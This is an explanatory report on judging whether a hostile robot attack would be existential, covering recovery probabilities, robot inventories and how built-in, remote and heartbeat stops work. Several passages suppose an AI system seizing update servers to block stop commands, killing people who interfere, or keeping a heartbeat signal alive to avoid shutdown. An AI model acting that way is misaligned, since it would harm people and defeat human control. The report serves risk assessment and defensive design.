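# Human recovery after a hostile robot attack: how to judge whether the harm would be existential

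## Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and the recovery test

Hostile robotic action is deliberate physical harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system or a human group inflicts using robots, drones or autonomous vehicles. People who study the largest disasters distinguish two kinds of outcome. A global catastrophe causes severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity can recover. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction, permanent collapse or permanent subjugation.

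Two hypothetical attacks each kill 500 million people. In the first, people cut the power to the robots' charging stations and factories, and the robots stop moving within weeks. Whole cities are in ruins, but governments, farms and universities still function in many countries, and the survivors can rebuild. In the second, the killing ends because the robots have won. Whoever or whatever directs them controls the power stations, ports, chip factories and weapons, and uses the robots to break up every attempt by people to organise. More than seven billion people survive, but they have no say over their future and no way of ever gaining one.

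Both attacks kill the same number of people, but only the second is existential, because only the second permanently takes away humanity's ability to shape the future. If the robots in the second attack wore out after ten years and people took back the power stations, the loss would not be permanent, and that attack too would be only a global catastrophe, however terrible the ten years had been.

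### What makes a catastrophe existential

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most people cite the later definition in his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which says that such a risk threatens the premature extinction of that life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". "Premature" excludes the extinction of a civilisation that meets some final physical limit after realising much of its potential. "Desirable" adds a value judgement, since a future could be long and technically advanced and still be worth very little. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

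These definitions are harder to apply to robot attacks than to asteroid impacts, because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and a machine civilisation that had killed every human might itself fit that description. Whether the attack was existential would then depend on the value of the machines' future. Bostrom's examples of a flawed outcome include a wealthy world of machines without consciousness, where arguably nobody would benefit from the wealth. For classifying attacks, it is simpler to use "humanity" in its ordinary sense, so that an attack that kills every human is existential whatever the machines do afterwards.

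Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome that becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form, with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Robots could in principle cause any of these. They could hunt down the last survivors, or destroy so much before they stopped that people never rebuilt. They could also win and keep control, as in the second attack above, and such permanent subjugation is a dystopia in Ord's sense.

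An existential catastrophe need not be cruel. Bostrom includes "plateauing", in which progress flattens out far below what humanity could have reached, for instance because a stable global regime blocks further change. A robot-enforced order that kept people fed, safe and powerless forever would qualify by this standard. A long but temporary setback would not, and Ord excludes "new dark ages" from his subject even though they would be terrible.

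A loss can count as "permanent" even if recovery is not strictly impossible. A comparison of the definitions written for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes a note in which Ord includes cases that leave "some remote chance of recovery", provided that most of the potential is gone. Ord leaves the threshold vague on purpose, and there is real disagreement about whether to judge the loss before or after the outcome is known. Suppose that robots rule for three centuries and a revolt then succeeds. Looking back (*ex post*), a historian would say that humanity's potential survived. On the day the robots won (*ex ante*), however, a revolt looked close to hopeless, so most of the future's expected value had gone. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses which standpoint a definition should take, and whether an *ex ante* definition should refer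 to lost potential or lost expected value. Anyone who classifies a scenario beforehand has to work *ex ante*, and the result will usually be a probability rather than a yes or no.

Many writers use "existential risk" to mean only extinction, which was the more common meaning according to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A reader who follows that usage would not count the second attack as existential, since most people survive it.

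### Why the death toll does not settle the class

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the difference between peace and the 99% war was greater. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone also prevents every later generation from existing. Bostrom roughly estimates that if a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for another billion years, at least 10^16 lives of normal length are still to come. That is more than a million for each person now alive.

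Parfit's comparison depends on whether the surviving 1%, about eighty million people at today's population, or their descendants ever rebuild. If they do, the war was a global catastrophe, by far the worst in history, but if they don't, it was an existential catastrophe, even though the same number of people died.

Some historical catastrophes killed enormous numbers of people without causing permanent loss. The Black Death killed between a quarter and more than half of the people of Europe, and possibly as much as 20% of the world's population, according to a review of Ord's book in Undark (2020), and Europe recovered. Bostrom points out that the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population over the last century. These cases are only partly reassuring about robots, because hostile robots, unlike a plague, could stay and stop the survivors from rebuilding.

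A low death toll can also be misleading. Ord says an existential catastrophe with delayed effects occurs at the point of no return, which may come well before the worst visible damage. If an AI system or a small group staged a coup and seized the last means of stopping its robots, humanity could lose its potential that same day, even if fewer people died than in an ordinary war.

The death toll is still evidence of whether humanity can recover, at least when it is extreme. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) considers a danger that directly kills 99.9999% of people, which today would leave about eight thousand alive. It leads to extinction only if the survivors cannot recover. But anything that kills so large a share must have a way of reaching practically everyone, which is good reason to doubt that the survivors are safe. A toll of 5%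 or 10% is very little evidence either way.

### The two questions and the formula

Passing the recovery test means that, after an attack, people could both end the robots' control and rebuild a civilisation with an open future. It helps to judge these two parts separately because they depend on different facts. Stopping the robots depends on things such as batteries, radio links and spare parts, while rebuilding depends on food, skills, tools, and how many people are left and where they are.

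Neither question will normally have a certain answer, so the test combines probabilities:

P(existential) = P(not stopped) × P(no recovery if not stopped) + P(stopped) × P(no recovery if stopped)

Each probability is conditional on the attack having begun. P(existential) is the chance that the attack ends in an existential catastrophe. P(stopped) is the chance that people disable the robots, or enough of them to end their control, within a period that the classifier fixes in advance, such as a year. P(not stopped) is one minus P(stopped). Without a fixed period, "not stopped" would come to mean "never stopped", and recovery would be impossible by definition.

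P(no recovery if not stopped) is the chance that humanity never regains an open future once people have missed that deadline. It can be well below one, although one would expect it to be high. Robots suffer attrition as damage, wear and missing parts put them out of action, and if nobody can replace the lost machines, robot rule may gradually end without a human victory. The probability approaches one if the robots have a self-sufficient machine economy, in which machines can supply their own energy, parts, chips and repairs indefinitely without human labour.

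P(no recovery if stopped) is the chance that the survivors never rebuild even though the robots no longer control anything. The literature disagrees about what to presume. Bostrom writes that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who describes a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not occur. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are less confident and treat the likelihood of a permanent loss as an open and important question. Bostrom's demand seems fair for attack scenarios. Robots that remain in control are themselves the reason recovery fails, but once people have disabled them, anyone describing a permanent collapse has to find another reason, such as an environment too damaged to farm.

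A little algebra brings out how the terms interact. Write *s* for P(stopped), *a* for P(no recovery if not stopped) and *b* for P(no recovery if stopped). Since P(not stopped) is 1 − *s*, the formula becomes:

P(existential) = *a* − *s*(*a* − *b*)

With *a* and *b* held fixed, a better chance of stopping the robots lowers the risk in proportion to the gap between them. If survivors would have as little hope of recovery after winning as after losing, the gap is zero and stopping the robots does not change how the harm is classed. In practice *b* does not stay fixed, which is one of the objections to treating the two questions separately. A long blackout might raise *s* by cutting off the robots' power, but people need electricity too, so it might also raise *b* by killing many of those who would have to rebuild. If *b* rises enough, the blackout makes an existential outcome more likely.

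### The four shutdown levers

A shutdown lever is any means by which people could disable robots, and there are four of them.

- A built-in stop is part of the robot itself: either an emergency stop, a control (usually a button) that brings dangerous motion to a halt, or a hardware-level stop, which cuts or blocks power to the actuators that move the machine through circuits that its main software cannot override.
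- A cut to power leaves each robot with only the energy it carries, so that it works until its battery or fuel tank is empty.
- A cut to communications separates robots from their operators and data centres, and disables those that cannot pursue their task with the computer they carry.
- A cut to production deprives the robots of replacements and spare parts, so that attrition steadily reduces their number.

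### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence that a danger has to get past before it can cause human extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps one that has started from reaching global scale. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, for example because people live scattered across the planet, some have several years' worth of stored food, and a few survivors might be able to rebuild.

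The chance that a danger causes extinction is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any factor halves *p*. The dangers that deserve most concern are those for which none of the three factors is negligible.

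The recovery test concerns response and resilience. It takes the attack as given, in effect setting *c* to one. Stopping the robots is mostly response and rebuilding is mostly resilience, but the match is inexact because people might stop the robots only after the damage had become global. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also say that the boundaries between the layers are not crisp. Their formula covers only extinction, while the formula for the recovery test has to include collapse and subjugation too. It is a sum because an attack can end in permanent loss either with the robots still in control or with the robots disabled.

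Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a reason to be more pessimistic about human resilience to robots than to most other dangers. Unlike an asteroid, a deliberate actor that tries to reach everybody, which they call an "agency risk", can anticipate how people plan to survive and act against those plans. One of their examples is an AI agent that kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Submarine crews, isolated peoples and people in shelters would be hard for a pandemic to reach, but they may be much less protected against an attacker that searches for them. For threats of this kind, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest response measures that would still work at a late stage, after infrastructure and social order have collapsed.

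### The likelihood of an attack

We can apply the test without knowing how likely a robot attack is. Bostrom describes the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), severity (how badly it affects them) and probability, but only scope and severity determine whether the risk is existential. An existential risk affects all or almost all future generations, and its severity is at least what Bostrom calls "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life.

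Convergence Analysis makes a related distinction between an existential catastrophe, which is the event, and an existential risk, which is the risk that the event occurs. The recovery test classifies events. To calculate the risk, one would have to multiply P(existential) by the probability that the attack happens. A classifier can answer both of the test's questions without estimating that probability.

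## Listing the robots and what each depends on

Whether people could stop an attack depends on which machines take part in it. A blackout would halt most factory arms at once but would not stop a drone already in the air with a full tank. Anyone applying the recovery test therefore has to begin by listing which classes of machine exist, how many there are, what harm they could do and what each needs to keep working.

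The list needs seven entries for each class of robot. The number of robots, their reach and their ability to do harm show how dangerous the class is. Their energy source shows whether cutting power would affect them, and where their computing runs shows whether cutting communications would. Knowing who repairs them helps predict how soon cutting production would have an effect.

The remaining entry is who can update the software, since that access could help either the defenders or the attacker. Many manufacturers send new software to their robots over the internet, so a company that can update every robot of a model could probably disable them all. But an attacker who took over the company's update system would reach just as many robots, and could turn them hostile or lock the company out.

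### How many robots there are

The most reliable count is of factory robots. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that 5 million were operating in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 more that year, 59% of them in China.

Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, more than any other organisation operates, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Most of them only move goods. Amazon has just a few thousand arms that can grasp an item or a parcel, according to an interview with the head of its robotics business in Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). For the wider market, the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025.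 That figure covers only a sample of 238 service robot suppliers, so actual sales were presumably higher.

The most quoted figure for humanoids is China's production of 100,000, but reports from December 2026 disagree about whether it refers to 2026 or 2027. A statement from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology shows that it refers to 2026. Wei Wei, who heads the ministry's science and technology department, told a press conference on 19 October 2026 that production would pass 100,000 "this year", according to Zhang (2026), in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*. The Chinese wording, reported by Li (2026) in *今年我国人形机器人整机产品产量预计将突破10万台*, is clearer because Wei gave more than 40,000 for the first half of the year and an expected 100,000 or more for the full year. Another ministry official had made the same forecast in July, according to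 Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026). The figure was still a forecast in October, and to meet it, makers would have had to build about 50% more humanoids in the second half of the year than in the first.

Far fewer humanoids are at work than these production figures suggest. The federation counted only about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) sold worldwide in 2025, and it notes that most applications are specialised and often need a remote human operator. A Chinese government programme aims for "deployment capacity at the 10,000-unit scale" by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). It makes sense to record both production and deployment, because production limits how many new machines an attacker could seize in a year, while deployment better indicates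 how many would be charged, connected and close to people on the day of the attack.

Four-legged robots are harder to count. Global Times' *China has over 400 humanoid robot models, surpassing half of global supply* (2026) reports that Chinese models make up nearly 70% of world sales, but that share alone doesn't give the number of units. China treats some of these robots as militarily useful. From 29 December 2026, its exporters need a licence to ship certain legged robots abroad, and Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) gives reconnaissance and bomb disposal as examples of the military uses behind the rule.

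These figures go out of date quickly, so every entry should be dated. The federation expects yearly installations of industrial robots to reach 806,000 in 2029. John Keilman reports in Mint that Morgan Stanley researchers project a billion humanoid robots by 2050. If that projection is even roughly right, a scenario set in 2050 needs a different inventory from one set today.

### Where the computing runs

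A robot's computing can run in three places, and the place decides which shutdown lever matters most.

- **On board.** The robot carries the computer that it needs for its task. Cutting its communications does not stop it, so people have to use a built-in stop, wait for its energy to run out or physically disable it.
- **On a nearby server.** A computer in the same building or on the same site controls the robot, often over a local wireless network. Cutting the site off from the internet may change nothing. People have to shut down the server or the local network, and the server may have its own backup power.
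- **In a distant data centre.** The robot needs a working connection over a long distance. People could break it at the robot's end, at the data centre or anywhere between them where no alternative route exists.

Many robots depend on computing in more than one place. Humanoids in China use a combination of cloud, local and on-board computing, according to IT Home's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. Such a robot might keep its balance with its own computer, get a map of the building from a local server and send spoken requests to a large AI model in a data centre. If people cut the outside connection, it could no longer interpret new requests, but it could still walk. The inventory should therefore list the robot's main functions separately and record what harm it could still do without each one.

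A robot fleet can depend heavily on computing outside the individual machines, as it does in Amazon's warehouses. A set of AI models called DeepFleet coordinates the robots' traffic there, and Amazon claims it has cut their travel time by 10%, according to Infobae. Without any central coordination, robots in narrow aisles would probably soon block one another, even if each could still drive.

Remote human operators belong in the same column because they supply the judgement that the robot's software lacks. A humanoid that needs an operator would be little use to a hostile AI system unless the system could do the operator's job. If its link fails, a robot may stop, carry on with its last task or do something in between, depending on its design.

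### The dependency table

The table gives typical cases, and individual models will differ. The numbers for road vehicles, drones and armed ground vehicles are order-of-magnitude estimates for about the end of 2025, not official counts. The last row is not a class of robot, but it belongs in the inventory for reasons given below.

| Class | Numbers | Reach | Ability to harm | Energy source | Where computing runs | Who can update software | Who repairs it |
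|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed industrial arms | 5 million in operation (2025) | A few metres around the mounting | High within reach, none beyond | Mains electricity | Controller beside the arm, sometimes a factory server | Factory owner, installer, maker | Factory technicians |
| Warehouse robots | Over 1 million at Amazon alone (2026) | Smooth floors of one building | Low to moderate: collisions and crushing | Battery, with chargers on site | On board for driving; servers for traffic | Warehouse operator, maker | On-site technicians |
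| Humanoids | Over 100,000 expected from Chinese makers in 2026 | Many places where people walk | Moderate: heavy, and able to hold some tools | Battery | Split between all three places, often with a human operator | Usually the maker | Maker or specialists |
| Four-legged robots | No firm count | Stairs, rubble, rough ground | Low unarmed, high with a weapon | Battery | Mostly on board, often with a human operator | Maker, sometimes the owner | Maker or specialists |
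| Autonomous vehicles | Thousands of driverless taxis; millions of cars with partial automation | Road network, for hundreds of kilometres | High: great mass at high speed | Battery or fuel | On board for driving; data centre for dispatch | Maker or fleet operator | Depots and garages |
| Small drones | Millions built each year | A few kilometres to tens of kilometres | High with explosives | Battery | Human pilot by radio or cable; some on-board guidance | Maker, user or military unit | Users with spare parts |
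| Long-range drones | Tens of thousands launched each year | Hundreds of kilometres or more | Very high: large explosive charge | Mostly liquid fuel | Mostly on board, often with satellite navigation | Armed force or maker, before launch | Mostly single-use |
| Armed ground vehicles | Perhaps thousands | A few kilometres to tens of kilometres | High: guns or explosives | Battery or fuel | Mostly a human operator by radio | Armed force, maker | Military workshops |
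| Infrastructure controls | No single count | Everyone whom the plant or network serves | High but indirect: loss of power or water, chemical release | Mains electricity with backup | Control room and on-site controllers | Operator, equipment supplier | Utility and plant engineers |

A robot stops working if it loses any one thing it needs, so people have to find only one such weakness in each class of robot. The hard part is distinguishing what a robot needs from what it merely uses. For example, a driverless taxi uses a data centre to find passengers, but it wouldn't need passengers in an attack. It would still need electricity or fuel, and people can calculate how long it could run on what it carries.

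Cutting off any one supply or service would not stop every class of robot. A failure of the electricity grid would eventually affect anything that recharges from it, but long-range drones burn fuel. People can hardly update or repair these drones in flight, so losing those services would do little to stop the ones already launched. Most of them destroy themselves when they strike, so an attacker could do enormous damage with them in a few days but could not use them to occupy a country for ten years unless factories kept producing more. This class may therefore matter much less by the second year than in the first week.

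People still appear in almost every row of the repair column. *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026), an article in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, reports that Amazon's most automated sites generally need 30% more staff for reliability, maintenance and engineering. Robots could take over some of this work, but fine handling remains difficult for them. Huxiu reports that Vulcan, an Amazon arm with a sense of touch, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to take an item from a shelf in early 2025, and that about 19% of requests went to human workers because the system could not plan the movement. Those results are more than a year old, and Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026. Still, an arm that fails to pick up one item in eleven is some way from being able to replace a damaged motor in another robot.

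Governments could fill in part of such a table from registers. China's industry ministry proposed in November 2026 to give every new robot a unique identification code, and more than 28,000 humanoids already had one by May, according to IT Home's *工信部就机器人"身份证"暂行办法征求意见* (2026). The proposed code identifies the manufacturer, the product and the individual machine. Officials generally lack such an inventory. The code would help them count robots and trace their makers, but they would still have to find out where each model's computing runs and who holds the passwords.

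### Who directs the robots and who could stop them

The table lists the people who can normally update or repair each class of robot. During an attack, these people may be unable or unwilling to help, depending on where the hostility comes from.

If an AI system acts on its own, against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, owners, manufacturers and governments all have reason to order a stop, but they may struggle to get the order through. If the system controls a company's update servers, it could block any command sent through them, so people would need a method outside its control, such as having a technician cut the power at a circuit breaker. They would also have no human commander to arrest or bargain with.

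When a human group commands the robots, the person with the authority to order a stop may be the attacker. Suppose a government turns its own armed vehicles on the population. Its defence ministry holds the command codes, so somebody else has to stop the vehicles. Officers could refuse to cooperate, a foreign manufacturer could disable the vehicles remotely, or opponents could cut off their fuel. But human attackers can also quarrel or surrender, and a ceasefire could halt the robots within hours without anyone cutting their power supply.

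A hijacked fleet is one that an outsider has taken from its rightful controller. The hijacker may be a human group or an AI system, so this source of hostility overlaps with the other two. It has its own entry because the rightful owner still wants the robots stopped, knows how they work and often has staff beside them. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles to change their software, and the mobile operator blocked the route the researchers had used. Both could act because the researchers had not locked them out. A malicious hijacker might change the passwords first, leaving the owner with only physical ways to stop the robots.

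A useful list records, for each class of robot, who could order a stop if the owner opposes the attack and who could if the owner leads it.

### Two common errors

Adding 5 million factory robots, a million Amazon robots and 100,000 humanoids gives 6.1 million machines. This total mixes machines in use with a forecast of one year's production, but the bigger problem with treating it as the size of an army is that most of the machines cannot leave the building they work in. Only 1.6% are humanoids. The federation's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing* defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", which in most cases means an arm bolted to the floor. Such an arm could kill somebody standing next to it, but everyone else could walk away.

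The inventory should still include fixed arms, because an attacker who controlled the factories could use them to build mobile robots. Their number is evidence of production capacity and should not go into estimates of how many robots could hunt people.

The opposite error is to leave out machines because they do not look like robots. Humanoids attract the attention, and some now weigh close to 200 pounds (about 90 kg), enough to crush a person they fall on, although their makers told Keilman they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by one. A car is far more dangerous. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 90 kg humanoid walking at 5 km/h has about 87 joules, while a 1,500 kg car at 100 km/h has about 580,000 joules, more than six thousand times as much. The comparison ignores what a humanoid might do with a weapon, but a list without vehicles would miss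 one of the most plausible ways to cause mass harm with civilian machines.

Infrastructure controls are even easier to overlook. These are the computers that open valves, switch power lines and run pumps, and an attacker could use them to hurt people without using any robots. They also affect the shutdown levers, since whoever controls the grid can keep the robots' chargers running while cutting power to homes and hospitals. In December 2015 hackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours, largely by travelling to substations and working the equipment by hand. For each control system, the inventory should therefore record whether people can operate the equipment by hand, and whether they could reach it with hostile robots in the way.

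## Checking the stop switches built into robots

The stop built into the robot is the fastest of the four shutdown levers. It usually works within a second or two, and it disrupts people's lives very little because homes and hospitals keep their electricity and communications. For each class of robot in the inventory, a classifier needs to know how many machines people could stop this way during an attack, and whether the attacker could prevent it. Both depend on how the stop works inside the machine.

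### From the button to the motor

Pressing the red emergency-stop button on a typical factory robot opens two electrical contacts, each in its own circuit. Both circuits run to a safety relay or safety controller, which is separate from the computer that plans the robot's movements. If either circuit opens, the relay or controller cuts off the actuators, the motors or cylinders that move the robot. It may open contactors, which are large switches in the motors' power supply. Many robots instead use "safe torque off", which blocks the signals that the motor's electronics need to feed it current, so the motor cannot produce torque even though the electronics still have power.

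An arm without motor power could drop under its own weight, so its joints also have brakes. An electric current holds each brake open while the robot works, and springs close it when the current stops. The German manufacturer mayr uses this fail-safe principle in its electromagnetic brakes, according to *How ready to install brakes help to ensure safety*. The stop button's circuits also carry current as long as the robot may run, so a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button.

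The main software has no part in this chain. Malicious code could command the arm to keep moving, but the motors would have no current, so this is a hardware-level stop. Other robots have a button that only sends a message to the main computer, which then has to stop the motors. The two kinds of button can look identical, so the classifier needs the wiring diagram or a test to tell them apart.

An attacker can sometimes reach even a separate safety controller, since many such controllers are small computers that run their own programs. In 2017 attackers got malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led staff to discover the intrusion. A stop made only of contacts, relays and contactors has no program for an attacker to alter.

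### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They differ in when the actuators lose power.

A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. On an arm run by ABB's IRC5 controller, the controller cuts power in the drive units that feed the motors, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. The brakes then close and the arm halts wherever it is. Machines without strong brakes may keep moving for a while, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the danger zone while a machine coasts to a stop.

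A category 1 stop slows the machine in a controlled way, then cuts the power. It suits an arm swinging a car door at speed, since a sudden halt might strain the joints or throw the door.

A category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the power on. During such a stop, Universal Robots' arms stay on their planned path as they slow down, according to the company's *Stop Categories*. An arm might stop this way when a worker walks up to it, hold its position and continue once the worker has left. wenglor's *Stop Category* explains that engineers may not use category 2 to stop a machine in case of danger.

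If the robot's software is hostile, a category 2 stop offers no protection, because the motors are still powered and the software can move them again. A category 1 stop brakes the robot before cutting power, but Schneider Electric notes that the controlled braking is not safety-relevant, which means that only the power cut is guaranteed. If an independent timer triggers the cut, hostile software can keep moving the robot for a second or two. If the cut instead waits for the main software to report that the arm has stopped, a false or missing report could delay it indefinitely. A category 0 stop avoids this delay by cutting power immediately, and it must take priority where a machine offers both categories, according to Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*.

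### What the standards require

The main standard on emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function. The machine must then ignore any start command until a person deliberately resets the button, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. The stop must also end dangerous movement without creating new hazards, so that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the button. Based on their risk assessment, engineers may choose a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, or a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power. The standard has been under periodic review since October 2025.

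All of this would be useful in an attack, but the rules on how much machinery one button stops are less helpful. That machinery is the button's "span of control", which can be part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines. Designers have to consider how much of the machine people can see from the button and whether they could recognise a hazard from there. In practice, a button stops roughly the machinery that the person pressing it can see.

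Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. The first part of the current edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself, and the second part covers robots installed in a workplace. The new first part requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It distinguishes three stops by purpose. A person triggers the emergency stop, a safety device such as a sensor that detects people triggers the protective stop, and workers use the normal stop to end a shift. The normal stop is partly meant to discourage workers from using the emergency stop for everyday purposes, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

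Engineers grade the reliability of safety functions by performance level, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest). According to IBF Solutions, the second part expects level *d* by default for the protective stop and level *c* for the emergency stop. The emergency stop's level can be lower because it is meant as a backup to fences, sensors and other safeguards. At level *c*, the probability of a dangerous failure must be below three in a million per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so fewer than 3 robots in 100 would lose their emergency stop in a year of continuous operation.

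That figure covers faults such as worn contacts and failed components, but not sabotage. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect the safety of industrial robots, but it does not apply to robots made before its publication in February 2025. Most of the robots now in factories are older than that.

### Hardware, software, remote and heartbeat stops

Robots outside factories often have other kinds of stop. One robot can have several kinds, and they can overlap. For example, a radio signal can trigger a hardware-level stop.

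| Type of stop | Who can trigger it | How many robots it reaches | If the robot's software is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-level | Anyone who can reach the button | Usually one robot, sometimes a group or production line | Still works if the safety circuit is separate |
| Software | Anyone with access to the control program | One robot, or all that the program controls | May fail, because the same software has to carry out the command |
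| Remote | Someone with a radio control or access to the fleet's control system | From one robot to a whole fleet | Works only if the link holds and the receiver cuts power through a separate circuit |
| Heartbeat | Anyone who can withhold or block the permission signal | Every robot that needs the signal | Works only if a separate circuit checks the signal and the attacker cannot supply it |

In the table, the stop that best withstands hostile software reaches the fewest robots, while those that could reach a fleet depend on communications or software that the attacker may control.

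Heartbeat stops seem promising because people do not have to get a command through to the robot. The robot halts when it stops receiving a regular signal that permits it to continue. For remote operation, Formant's *Handle disconnections safely* describes a heartbeat from the operator that lets a robot's program detect a lost connection within milliseconds and uses less than 0.004 megabits per second.

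Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes the heartbeat on Spot, the company's four-legged robot. The robot has a list of programs that must check in with it, each within a set time limit. Every time a program checks in, the robot gives it a new number. At the next check-in, the program must return that number with all its binary digits flipped, which shows that the program is running and can still communicate with the robot. A wrong answer does not restart the program's timer. If any program exceeds its limit or requests a stop, the robot cuts power to its motors. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* gives an example in which Spot needs permission from both a remote fleet-management program and a second program, so either could stop it.

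Whoever sets up the robot decides how much protection this gives. Spot's main time limit can be as long as 65,530 seconds, which would let the robot work for about 18 hours after losing the signal. Since version 3.3 of Spot's software, owners can also run the robot without this service. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* confirms that having no emergency-stop configuration is now valid, and describes a newer system that covers some of the same functions. Boston Dynamics calls the original heartbeat "software-implemented", although the robot's firmware, its low-level built-in software, checks the communications of one program on the list. An attacker who took over the program that gives permission could keep giving it.

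A heartbeat is harder to take over if several independent organisations have to send it. Suppose a robot needs permission from three organisations. An attacker would have to control all three or alter the part of the robot that checks for their signals. If each organisation is reachable 99.9% of the time, the robot has permission 0.999³ = 99.7% of the time, so lost signals leave it idle for about 26 hours a year. Most warehouse owners could probably tolerate that, but a hospital might not.

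A heartbeat can also work alongside a hardware stop. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, Spot can have both hardware and software stops, and any one of them keeps the motors off while it is active. The inventory should therefore record the type of stop, the time limit, and who could change the settings, not just that a robot "has an emergency stop".

### Why switching off a walking robot can hurt people

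Brakes can hold a factory arm still, but a humanoid needs its motors to make constant small corrections to stay upright. If it loses power, "it can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told Mint. If a 90 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 700 joules (mass times gravity times height), about eight times the robot's kinetic energy when it walks at 5 km/h.

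Four-legged robots are lower and steadier than humanoids, but Boston Dynamics warns that Spot, too, will drop if its motors suddenly lose power. A stop that makes a robot fall is hard to reconcile with ISO 13850, which requires a stop that adds no hazards and that people can use without hesitation. A nurse would have good reason to hesitate before stopping a malfunctioning humanoid next to a patient, because it could fall on the patient.

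Robot makers have tried several ways to prevent or control falls. Spot can sit down before cutting the power, and Boston Dynamics encourages programmers to use this option where possible. The founder of the German company Neura Robotics told Mint that its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, collapses onto itself like an imploding building when it detects a fault and cannot recover its balance. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, avoids the problem by putting its robots' arms on a wheeled base with the battery at the bottom. There is no agreed solution yet, but Mint reported in 2026 that an ISO expert panel was examining what happens when humanoids lose stability and expected to publish a standard by mid-2028.

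Robots without legs can also be dangerous to stop. A drone whose motors lose power over a crowd will fall on the people below, and braking matters more than switching off the engine in a car at motorway speed. Abhinandan Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that halting a physical action midway can create new risks. He recommends testing industrial robots by withdrawing their permission at random points in a task, comparing what they do with an approved plan, and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuators. These results would be far more useful to a classifier than a maker's assurance that the robot has a stop switch.

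The gentle methods are less reliable in an attack because a robot needs working software to sit down or fold up safely, and an attacker may have changed that software. Compromised software could accept the command to sit without carrying it out. One remedy is a separate timer that gives the robot a few seconds to get into a safe position, then cuts the power whatever the robot does. This is a category 1 stop with a timer that the main software can't control. During a real attack, people would usually want the power off at once anyway, because a falling robot endangers only those next to it, and they are probably in more danger if it stays standing.

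### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Directive requires emergency stops on all machines, with two exemptions, according to The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*. Following ISO 10218 is voluntary, but since 7 September 2026, if a manufacturer follows it, its robots are legally presumed to meet the directive's requirements on the points the standard covers.

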